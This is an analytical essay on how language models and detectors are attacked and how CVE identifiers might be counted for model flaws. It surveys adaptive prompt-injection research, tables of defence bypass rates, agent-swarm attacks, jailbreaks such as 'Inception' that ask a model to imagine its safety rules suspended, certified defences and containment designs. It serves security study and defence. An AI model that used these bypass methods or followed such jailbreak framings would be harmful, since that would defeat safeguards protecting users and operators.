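When attention moved to language models, many researchers went back to testing defences against fixed lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested twelve such defences, of four kinds, against attackers who could adapt.

Three defences add instructions to the prompt, for example by marking which text is trustworthy or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate model to filter the main model's inputs or outputs. The last two depend on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. One of these, MELON, runs the model again with the user's request replaced by a dummy task. If the model takes the same action both times, planted text probably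 caused it, rather than the user's request.

The attack methods were also of four kinds. The first followed gradients. The second used a language model that the researchers trained to attack by reinforcement learning, based on scores for its attempts. The third was a search program in which a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work.

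Seven of the twelve defences can be compared directly because the researchers tested them on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using AgentDojo. AgentDojo simulates office and travel tasks in which an attacker plants text in the material the model reads. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Kind | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
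|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard did best, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the model completed by about half. The remaining five defences did no better. The search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, from a reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO, an optimised protective prompt. It succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both rely on training, and against Data Sentinel, the other hidden check.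 The published attack success rates for most of the twelve defences had been near zero.

Human competitors did even better than the search program. At least one competitor succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both had tried, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. That comparison favours the humans because it counts hundreds of them as one attacker. The best single competitor reached 75 per cent.

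Keeping the defence secret gave some protection, though not much. Against MELON running on the model Llama 3.3 70B, the search program succeeded 76 per cent of the time without being told about the defence and 95 per cent once it had the details.

The attackers in these experiments had advantages that a criminal might lack. The search program had access to each filter's confidence score, and Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Someone who plants text in a web page usually can't watch the victim's assistant respond, but can often subscribe to the same assistant and practise on it. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically took only 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence.

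Other tests also suggest that a defence's score depends heavily on the attacker, though the effect is not always as large. *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports that Zhan and colleagues defeated eight defences against injected text in 2025, with success rates above 50 per cent. In tests using a small model called Qwen3-4B, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones, a much smaller rise than in the table.

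### The stronger models of 2026

The fixed attacks of 2024 hardly ever work on leading models now. Even attacks that people devised in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this meant the problem was solved.

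The Google DeepMind team built 100 simulated tasks. In one, a user asks the model to book a tutoring session, and the booking tool's reply contains planted text. The attacker wins if the model then enters certain blood-pressure readings in a health app. The team chose harmless goals like this one so that a model couldn't pass the test just by recognising a dangerous request. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per task in total.

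With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the most robust target was Gemini 4 Argon itself, which withstood the attack in 87 of the 100 tasks over the first 150 attempts and in 66 over all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood all 320 attempts in only 10 tasks, and three leading open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, did so in one each. When weaker Gemini models attacked, Gemini 4 Argon withstood all of them for 150 attempts, so a supplier who had tested only against those models would have reported a perfect score.

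The researchers switched off the protections Google normally puts around its models, so the results apply to the models and not to Google's products. In a smaller comparison with those protections on, a weaker attacker with 25 queries succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Developers now publish their own figures in system cards, which describe a new model's tests. OpenAI's show that its models fail more often on indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the model reads while working, than on direct attacks typed into the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives robustness scores of 99.99 and 97.13 per cent for GPT-6 Sol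 in October, so nearly 3 per cent of indirect attacks still succeeded.

Anthropic's figures include the best evidence against the claim that most defended models remain open to attack. The Decoder reports that attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios in which Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5. On a broader Gray Swan test, they succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it covers.

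Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but if the scenarios were a random sample, a true success rate of 2.3 per cent would still produce that result about one time in twenty. Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards.

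Most of these figures concern prompt injection. For jailbreaks, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on three Claude models, covering 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The models withstood most attempts, but sustained automated attacks could still jailbreak them.

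### "This input" and "some input"

Suppose a researcher reports a particular shirt to the detector's developer, who retrains the detector on photographs of the shirt until it recognises the wearer. Whether this fixes the flaw depends on which of two claims the report made.

The single-input claim is that input x defeats version v of the model. The existence claim is that some input within the attacker's budget defeats version v. The budget covers the number of attempts, the computing power and the kinds of input that the attacker can supply. If S is the set of inputs that such an attacker could find and use, the two claims are:

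- Single input: x defeats v.
- Existence: there is at least one input in S that defeats v.

The retrained detector is version v+1, and x no longer defeats it. To make the existence claim false, the developer would also have to ensure that no other input in S defeats v+1. Testing a thousand shirts that fail wouldn't establish this, because a single shirt that works would prove the existence claim. S can also be enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word messages, though most are gibberish.

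The same two claims apply to ordinary software, but a programmer can often settle both with one change. Bitdefender demonstrated the camera overflow with a particular over-long request. Blocking only that request would not have fixed the camera. Checking the length of every request before copying it prevents the overflow for all over-long requests, including those that nobody has thought of. Detector developers have no known equivalent of the length check. They can add more examples to the training data and hope that the model generalises from them.

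Without the budget, the existence claim would be trivial. Every password-protected account has an input that lets a stranger in, the password, but this isn't a vulnerability if guessing it would take 10²³ attempts. A model could in theory be secure in the same way, if its adversarial inputs exist but take too much computation to find. Nasr and colleagues accept that kind of security but don't think a defence qualifies if a day on a cluster of rented processors would defeat it.

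CVE IDs identify flaws, not exploits, so an ID for a model flaw would normally cover the claim that attacks exist rather than one particular attack. The detector's record would state that printed patterns can hide people from it. That would be accurate, but it would probably apply to the next version too, so open identifiers would accumulate. An identifier for one shirt would be easy to close, since the developer could retrain the detector and list the new version as unaffected. The shop's scanner would then stop showing the warning, even though a thief could still evade the detector by wearing a different shirt.

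Some flaws lie between the two. A planted backdoor may respond to many variants of one trigger, and replacing the file with a clean copy stops them all. Similarly, a jailbreak technique might cover thousands of wordings, all of which one round of training defeats. Closing an identifier for such a family of variants could be worthwhile if the supplier can fix the family independently of other flaws and someone tests the fix with new variants.

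### How small success rates add up

An attacker can usually try again, so an attack that works only 1 per cent of the time can still get through. A supplier might consider that rate good enough and object that it is too strict to count a model as open to attack whenever a successful attack exists. A 1 per cent failure rate may be acceptable for a feature that sometimes misunderstands its user, where no one is retrying until it fails.

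If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent, this probability is about 10 per cent for 10 attempts, 63 per cent for 100 and 99 per cent for 500. To keep it below 1 per cent over 500 attempts, the supplier would have to reduce p to about 1 in 50,000. Even OpenAI's 0.05 per cent success rate for direct attacks would give an attacker a 39 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts.

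A success rate means little unless readers know what it counts. In tests of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, and the resulting success rate was 1 per cent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. The rate would be far more reassuring if it were the share of environments breached within 100 attempts than if it were the share of single attempts that worked.

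Real attempts are seldom independent, which can help attackers or defenders. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's success rates for strong attacks on that model as 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after 10 and 63 per cent after 100. Independent attempts at 4.7 per cent would have reached about 38 per cent after 10 and 99 per cent after 100. The actual rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of all scenarios are impossible to attack and each attempt on the other half has a 2 per cent chance of success. The average success rate per attempt is 1 per cent, but 100 attempts per scenario would succeed in only 43 per cent of scenarios, and more attempts could never raise that above 50 per cent.

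Repeated attempts are also not independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, sending that input 500 times amounts to one attempt. Slight variations on one idea may add little more. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of successful attacks may be mostly one attack repeated. A supplier can also reduce the number of useful attempts by suspending accounts after suspicious failures, but this does little against someone who practises on a downloaded copy.

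An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13 of 100 tasks within 150 attempts. If every attempt on every task had the same small chance of success, attacks would have succeeded in about 26 tasks by the 320th attempt. Kurakin and colleagues counted 34. With only 100 tasks, some of that difference could be luck, but it is what one would expect if the attacking agents read each other's notes.

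### What a certified defence guarantees

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that, for a limited set of inputs, no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed answer then can't change for any alteration of the original picture smaller than

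R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

The formula comes from calculating the most damage an alteration of size d could do. Because the noise already blurs the picture, a small alteration leaves most of the possible noisy copies nearly as likely as before. In the worst case, it lowers the leading answer by d/σ standard deviations on the normal curve and raises the runner-up by the same amount. The answer stays the same until the two meet, when d equals R.

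If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) ≈ −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. No alteration smaller than R can change the answer, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

But a radius of 0.64 is very small for a picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who spread an alteration of that size evenly would change each value by less than 0.002, which is invisible. If a printed shirt covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.3, the alteration has a size of about 26, or forty times the radius. The certificate offers no protection against the shirt, though this doesn't show that the shirt would fool the model.

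More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it hides details the classifier relies on, so pA tends to fall. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter could certify correct answers at a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection. The remaining pictures either got a wrong answer or had a smaller radius. The proof guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a classifier can be certifiably wrong. Since nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly for a large network, the program estimates them from a sample of noisy copies, with a small chance of error.

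Certificates are harder to apply to language models. An attacker sending a malicious email can write whatever seems likely to work, rather than making small changes to an innocent email. A proof that the model's answer survives a few changed words doesn't cover a completely different message.

### Containing the harm

A developer who can't stop a model from being fooled can still limit what happens afterwards. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an AI attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail was ordinary application code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A check like this suits cases where the developer knows in advance what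 information must stay secret.

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, applies the same idea to assistants that take actions. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted emails or web pages, but it can't use tools and can only return information. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks a set of rules before every action. Microsoft's FIDES also tracks the flow of information and enforces fixed rules on it.

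If a user asks the email assistant to summarise the inbox, its plan is to read the messages and summarise them, with no step for sending anything. An attacker's email can still fool the second model and spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that forwards the invoice. The model therefore remains open to attack, even though the leak no longer happens. If the leak had a CVE ID, the assistant's supplier could reasonably close that ID.

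Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their main tests because their attack was bound to fail wherever the assistant's plan didn't depend on the planted text. They also pointed out that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what an assistant can do. A user who says "do whatever my landlord's email asks" wants the email to determine the plan. Even with a fixed plan, an attacker can corrupt the information it uses. If the user asks for an invoice to be paid and the assistant takes the account number from an email, a false number will misdirect the money unless a rule requires checking it against a trusted record.

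It is still uncertain whether these designs withstand attackers who study their rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test in which the attacker knows the policy, tries to forge the labels that record where information came from, and tries to talk users into approving bad actions. In June, the paper described the outcome of a strong test of this kind as unknown.

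Containment also requires a harmful action to block. When a jailbreak produces dangerous instructions, the text itself is the harm, so only a check on the output could contain it, and that check has to recognise dangerous text in any form. With the shirt, the detector fails by reporting that no one is there, and the software around it can't distinguish this from an empty shop without another source of information, such as the infrared camera or a member of staff at the door.

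## How many identifiers one flaw should get

If a CNA accepts that the printed shirt reveals a vulnerability, even though nobody can fully fix it, the CNA has to decide how many CVE IDs to assign. It could assign one to gradient descent, one to each detector that the shirt fools, or one to every modified copy of those detectors. If CNAs applied the same rule to all public models, the catalogue could gain anywhere from one record to about three million, depending on the rule.

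### The counting rules

Under the CVE Program's rules, two flaws should have separate IDs if they are independently fixable, meaning that a supplier could fix either without fixing the other. In the 2020 version of the rules, which Spring and colleagues used, the test was whether a separate code fix is possible. The two overflows that Bitdefender found in Dahua's firmware are independently fixable, because adding a length check for one does not fix the other. But if one error can occur only as a result of another, the two count as one vulnerability.

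When one flaw affects several products, the number of IDs depends on why they are all affected. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share an ID, even if each supplier has to release its own update. Two web browsers that each have a buffer overflow in their own code get two IDs.

Several products can also be vulnerable because they use the same specification or functionality. If there is no secure way to use that specification or functionality, as with SSL 3.0, the products share one ID. Otherwise, each product gets its own. Spring and colleagues give the example of floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle fractions. It has known errors, but programmers can work around them safely, so a flaw such as CVE-2006-6499 is attributed to the program that handled them badly.

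| Situation | 2020 rule | Current rule | CVE IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws are independently fixable | 7.2.1 | 4.2.11 | One per flaw |
| One flaw depends entirely on another | 7.2.2 | 4.2.15 | One |
| CNA can't tell whether flaws are independently fixable | 7.2.3 | 4.2.12 | One |
| Products share vulnerable code | 7.2.4 | 4.2.13 | One |
| Products have the same flaw but share no vulnerable code | 7.2.4 | 4.2.13 | One per product |
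| Specification has no secure use | 7.2.5.b | 4.2.14 | One |
| Specification has a secure use | 7.2.5.a | 4.2.14 | One per known vulnerable product |
| CNA can't tell whether products share code or a secure use exists | 7.2.4, 7.2.5.c | 4.2.13, 4.2.14 | One per product |

Under the rules, a CNA should assign one ID if it can't tell whether two flaws are independently fixable, but two if it can't tell whether two products share vulnerable code. Spring and colleagues explain the first rule by saying that IDs are easier to split later than to merge. CNAs assigning IDs to flaws in models will often have both doubts at once.

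The counting rules have hardly changed since 2020. The CVE Program used to require separate IDs for independently fixable flaws and now recommends them. It also says CNAs should use their judgement when interpreting "Independently Fixable".

### One ID for gradient descent

CERT/CC published VU#425163, its note on neural networks trained by gradient descent, in March 2020. According to CERT/CC, an attacker who can influence what such a network classifies can take one input and find another, within a set distance of it, that the network gives a different label of the attacker's choosing.

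CERT/CC's claim is more plausible if ε, which it calls "arbitrary", stands for some small budget of changes. "Arbitrary" can't mean "however small", because a network's output changes continuously. Unless x lies exactly on the boundary between two labels, every input close enough to x gets the same label. In the attacks CERT/CC knew of, finding x′ took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers. In one attack, stickers on a closed test course made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes.

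CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adding other protections around the model and training models on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* examined whether the 2020 rules would justify giving the flaw a CVE ID. Three of the paper's four authors had helped to write the note. Spring and colleagues found grounds for calling the flaw a vulnerability, then considered how many IDs it should get. The flaw doesn't depend on another one, so rule 7.2.2 doesn't apply. The rule on shared code doesn't apply either, because two programmers can implement gradient descent without sharing any code. That leaves rule 7.2.5, which covers flaws that come from a specification or functionality. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so they applied 7.2.5.b,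 which requires a single ID for all affected products.

They found no obstacle in the remaining rules. The flaw was public and fell within CERT/CC's scope as a coordinator, and the algorithm was publicly available and used in systems that customers control. They concluded that the note seemed to qualify for a CVE ID under the rules.

The current rule, 4.2.14, has nearly the same wording, so their argument would still lead to one ID. The argument is weakest where it moves from "no known secure method" to "no secure method". Researchers are still working on robust training, and a CNA that considered it an open question whether a secure method exists should assign an ID to each known vulnerable product, so the same facts could justify either one ID or thousands.

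Spring and colleagues' reading seems the more natural one, though the rules don't require a CNA to adopt it. Someone might also object that a secure use already exists, because a museum that sorts its own scanned photographs with a neural network gives attackers no way to supply an input. But SSL 3.0 is also safe on a network with no attackers, and nobody would call that a secure use.

### Why CERT/CC's analysts hesitated

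When the four researchers discussed their conclusion with CERT/CC's analysts, several participants thought VU#425163 belonged in a list of weakness types such as CWE.

One concern was that nobody owns gradient descent. It has many variants, and the basic method for training neural networks dates from the late 1980s. Spring and colleagues considered using patents to settle ownership, since an inventor can patent a particular model for a particular purpose but not a general algorithm. Patents didn't settle it, because a standards body can be responsible for an algorithm that nobody could patent. The lack of an owner doesn't rule out an ID, since CNAs also assign IDs to flaws in abandoned software. But users of abandoned software can usually replace it, whereas nearly every alternative to a neural network is another network trained in the same way.

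The analysts also pointed out that some models are much more exposed to attackers than others, so a product containing a network trained by gradient descent could still be hard to exploit. This objection is weak, because the flaw in Dahua's cameras has a CVE ID even though some of the vulnerable cameras are on isolated networks.

Another concern was that many organisations must, under their own patching rules, promptly fix any flaw with a CVE ID. The only known remedy for this flaw was to add layers of protection around the model, so many of the analysts found it easier to think of the flaw as a weakness.

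The note's wording supports them. CERT/CC says it notified no suppliers because the information is "generic" and doesn't describe a specific instance of the problem. This barely weakened the case for an ID under the looser 2020 rules, but the current definition begins with "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product", and a note that describes no instance fits that definition poorly. CWE-1039 already covered the weakness when CERT/CC published the note, so a CVE ID would have added little except an obligation to provide a fix, which nobody could do.

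Spring and colleagues left the matter open. They didn't know whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

### What happened with MD5

The best precedent for giving an identifier to a flaw in an algorithm is CVE-2004-2761, which covers the weakness in MD5. Despite the year in its number, MITRE reserved and published the ID on 5 January 2009 (MITRE, *CVE-2004-2761*). Six days earlier, researchers had announced that they had used the weakness to forge a certificate authority's credentials, which would let them vouch for fake websites.

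MITRE's record for CVE-2004-2761 lists the supplier, product and version as "n/a". Other databases supplied these details. For example, *CVE-2004-2761* (2009), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the product as MD5 and the supplier as the IETF, which published the MD5 standard. A record for gradient descent would have no supplier to name, and a CNA would have to list the product as either the algorithm itself or some of the many products that use models trained with it.

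Debian and Ubuntu, which each distribute Linux with thousands of software packages, treated the MD5 identifier differently. Debian's *CVE-2004-2761* dismisses the flaw as a general weakness that doesn't need tracking package by package. Ubuntu's *CVE-2004-2761* (2009) lists the versions of Firefox and of a security library called NSS that fixed the problem. The record also links to advisories from Cisco, Microsoft and Red Hat, and to a 2018 US government advisory on medical devices. A shared identifier for an algorithm can therefore be useful for years if each supplier can act on it. Suppliers could stop accepting MD5 and switch to a stronger method, but a supplier whose product contains a neural network has no such replacement.

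MD5 is also a precedent for giving products their own IDs. NVD's *CVE-2020-5229* covers a flaw in Opencast, a system for managing video recordings. Versions before 8.1 stored passwords using MD5 and added only the username as protection against guessing. The Opencast developers could fix that without anyone changing MD5. If CNAs followed that pattern with models, they could assign one ID to gradient descent and another to each product that relied on it carelessly, possibly including the shop's camera system.

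### One shirt, two detectors

Spring and colleagues also asked what would happen if CNAs assigned identifiers by trained model instead of by algorithm. Xu and colleagues had shown that their shirt could hide its wearer from versions of Faster R-CNN and YOLO v2 trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. They released no code and didn't identify the exact model files. For the thought experiment, Spring and colleagues chose a Faster R-CNN file from torchvision, a free software library, and a YOLO v2 file for a program called darknet. They inferred from Xu and colleagues' paper that the shirt would work on both, but didn't report testing it. A CNA would want that test, since two models trained on the same photographs can have different weights and make different mistakes.

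Spring and colleagues used one nickname, "CVE-tee", for the candidate ID. Under the counting rules, it should probably be two IDs, because the two detectors have different designs and weights, and retraining one does not fix the other. Both were trained on the COCO photographs, so if the fault lay in that dataset, an ID for the dataset might make sense. Spring and colleagues mention that possibility and leave it for future work.

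Independent fixability is hard to test even for a single model. A programmer can usually tell from the code whether a length check in one function will affect another function. But retraining a detector may change every weight, so the only way to find out what else it fixed or broke is to test the new version. If neither of two flaws has a known fix, the CNA can't apply the test and should assign a single ID.

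Developers can retrain a detector to recognise one shirt and still leave it vulnerable to others, so the test, read literally, would give every shirt a new ID. Treating the shirts as exploits of one flaw, and the retraining as an incomplete fix, makes more sense. But the current rules let a CNA either keep the old ID after an incomplete fix or assign a new one, so four rounds of retraining in a year could leave the catalogue with one open record or five.

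### Copies, derivatives and reimplementations

Faster R-CNN appeared in 2015 as a MATLAB program. Its authors later released a Python version, and other people have since rebuilt it for most of the popular machine-learning libraries. Many of these versions come with weights trained on COCO. Spring and colleagues thought the versions might be similar enough to share an ID, but expected that tracking them all would be hard.

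The number of identifiers a flaw should get depends on what "vulnerable code" means for a model. A detector's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, and the program that runs it can be free of mistakes, so it seems reasonable to count the weights as code. Every exact copy of a model file would then share the original's ID.

A compressed copy should usually share the identifier too. Compression typically means storing each weight less precisely, without new training, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The shirt might work slightly better or worse on the compressed detector, but if it works, the flaw almost certainly came from the original.

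It is harder to decide whether a fine-tuned derivative needs its own ID. A developer fine-tunes a model by training its existing weights further, for example on pictures from the shop's own cameras. This may change every weight slightly, even though the derivative inherits most of the original's behaviour. The derivative's developer could also train it to recognise the shirt, which wouldn't help users of the original. Being able to fix the derivative separately doesn't by itself justify a second ID, because the 2020 rules made an explicit exception for products that share the same code but that suppliers can fix separately. It matters more whether the flaw survived the fine-tuning, which can only be determined by testing. A CNA that can't tell whether the derivative inherited the flaw should assign a separate ID.

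A reimplementation trained from scratch should normally get its own ID if the shirt works on it, because it shares the original's design and perhaps its training photographs, but not its weights.

Under this reading, each set of original weights gets an ID, which covers its copies and any derivatives known to have inherited the flaw. CNAs already treat a vulnerable code library that other products include similarly. The drawback is also the same, since the owner of a product has to know which weights it contains.

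### Models that change without a new version

YOLO v2 is a fixed file, but the maker of a chatbot that runs on its own servers can change it overnight without renaming it.

In 2020, the CVE Program's rule 7.4.5 barred CNAs from assigning IDs to flaws in other organisations' services if customers didn't control those services. An outside researcher who found such a flaw therefore couldn't get an ID from an independent CNA. The service's owner could assign one, but only if customers or peers had to act to resolve the flaw. Version 4.0 of the rules removed these restrictions in August 2024, so many flaws in hosted models that had been ineligible for an ID became eligible for one. The CVE Program's *CNA Workshop 2024 Meeting Notes* (2024) list the change among the three biggest in that version, with the comment "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!"

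Naming the affected version is also difficult. The 2020 rules required every record to include an affected or fixed version, and the current rules also mention dates as a way to identify what is affected. Dahua already used firmware build dates for its cameras, which owners can look up. But a chatbot's users often have no way of knowing when it last changed.

Suppose a jailbreak works in 40 of a researcher's 100 attempts on 3 March, but in only 2 of 100 on 20 March. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the supplier probably changed something, but the researcher can't tell what changed (the weights, a filter or the hidden instructions) or on which day. If the jailbreak starts working again in May, the cause could be the old flaw or a new one with the same symptom. Because the CNA can't tell whether there are two independently fixable flaws, it should use one ID and list the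 dates on which the jailbreak is known to have worked. Assigning a new ID for every silent change would require information that only the supplier has.

### One jailbreak, several companies

CERT/CC has already had to decide how many identifiers to give attacks that work on more than one company's model, though it used its own VU numbers, not CVE IDs. Its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (January 2025) covers one jailbreak of one model. The attacker asks about a particular period in history and, once the conversation is set there, moves on to forbidden subjects.

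Three months later, CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). In one of the jailbreaks, called "Inception", the attacker asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario in which its safety rules don't apply. CERT/CC names Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek among the services vulnerable to it. One number, VU#667211, covers both jailbreaks and all the services.

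One VU note can cover several CVE IDs or a problem outside the CVE Program's scope, so it doesn't settle how many CVE IDs there should be. If jailbreaks qualify for CVE IDs, the CVE rules point to more than one. Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek run different weights, and each can train its own model to resist "Inception" without helping the others. If both jailbreaks work on all three services and each company can fix them separately, there should be six CVE IDs.

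There is no common specification for refusals, and each company develops its own training. This weakens the argument for reducing the six to two, which is that the companies all teach their models to refuse in similar ways and that no secure version of the method exists. Spring and colleagues made the same argument about gradient descent, where it is stronger. Still, a user who wants to know whether "Inception" works on a given chatbot would find one page listing the chatbots more convenient than six records. CERT/CC's single note is better for describing the attack, and separate CVE IDs are better for tracking which companies have dealt with it.

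### The total under three rules

The table shows how much the counting rule matters for a hypothetical 100 widely used models, each with four versions released over a year. It assumes that each version is open to five classes of attack: evasion, jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoning and extraction. Real models are rarely open to all five (a person detector, for example, has no refusals to jailbreak), so the figures in the middle row are somewhat high.

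| Counting rule | Calculation | CVE IDs |
|---|---|---|
| One per algorithm | Gradient descent | 1 |
| One per model, version and attack class | 100 × 4 × 5 | 2,000 |
| One per derivative in a public repository | Public models on Hugging Face | About 2,960,000 |

The last figure comes from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of models. news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026) reports that the company's analysis of January to August 2026 covered 2.96 million public model repositories. Hugging Face (2026) put the number at more than 2 million in 2025. According to AI World, the collection's second million took 335 days, a rate of about 1.1 million a year.

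Many of these repositories contain compressed or fine-tuned versions of a few popular models. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 180 to 210 more added each day. Even one ID per new derivative would require about 66,000 to 77,000 IDs a year for Qwen alone.

Spring and colleagues expected far fewer, estimating that IDs for model objects would add no more than several hundred a year to the roughly 20,000 that CNAs were then assigning. They didn't show how they reached this figure. It is hard to reconcile with their claims that every released machine-learning system would have open CVE IDs and that numbering models would take several orders of magnitude more IDs than numbering algorithms. If models needed only several hundred IDs a year, the latter claim would mean that algorithms needed only about one.

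Their estimate is still reasonable if CNAs assign IDs only for flaws in well-known original models and let versions share an ID. The CVE Program already lets one ID cover many versions of a product, and a new version that still has the flaw doesn't need another. In the example, that reduces 2,000 IDs to 500 (100 models × 5 classes), and later years would add IDs only for new models and newly found flaws. If suppliers updated their models monthly, the total would still be 500, whereas giving each version its own ID would bring it to 6,000.

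The rules don't support giving each derivative its own ID as a general practice, since most derivatives that have a flaw inherited it from a model they were built on. Sharing an ID keeps the number of IDs low but leaves users with a lot of work. If a record described a flaw in one of Qwen's original models, somebody would still have to test a fine-tuned version to find out whether the flaw was there.

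## Identifiers already issued for flaws in AI products

CNAs have assigned well over a thousand CVE IDs to flaws in AI products, so the rules can be compared with some actual assignments. Most of these flaws are ordinary coding mistakes. Others are in applications that let a fooled model do damage. Records about a model's own errors are rare, but one appeared in December 2019 and another in March 2020, and the two had quite different outcomes.

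### Two early records about models

Apple's Face ID unlocks an iPhone when it recognises the owner's face. Wish Wu of Ant-Financial's Light-Year Security Lab found that a 3D replica of the owner could unlock it too. The flaw's identifier is CVE-2019-8760. According to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019), the company dealt with it "by improving Face ID machine learning models".

Like the printed shirt, the replica is an evasion attack. But Face ID controls access to the phone, and a stranger with a replica clearly shouldn't get in, so the difficult question of whose security policy applies to the shop's detector doesn't arise here.

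INCIBE's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019) lists all versions of iOS before 13.0 as affected, without naming the machine-learning model, and classifies the flaw as an authentication problem. Listing the operating system version makes the record as easy to use as the one for Dahua's cameras. An iPhone owner can check the version number and install iOS 13, and a company can run the same check on every phone it manages.

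NVIDIA would reserve CVE IDs for frameworks and applications, but Apple fixed this flaw by changing a trained model, and the CVE record still worked. Apple doesn't state in its notice whether the new models reject every replica or only replicas like Wu's, and the history of defended image classifiers suggests that a good enough replica might still have succeeded. Apple listed the flaw as fixed anyway, and a better replica would presumably have received a new ID. Apple was unusually well placed to respond because it trains the model, designs the sensors and delivers the updates, while a camera supplier that downloaded a public detector controls much less.

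The other early record, CVE-2019-20634, concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, which filters companies' email. One of its engines, MLX, uses machine learning to score messages for spam, and the product wrote scores into each message's header, the technical information that mail programs normally hide. Researchers showed that an attacker could collect enough of these scores to train a copy of the model, then study the copy to learn what kind of email would score well. The record therefore covers an extraction attack used to prepare an evasion attack.

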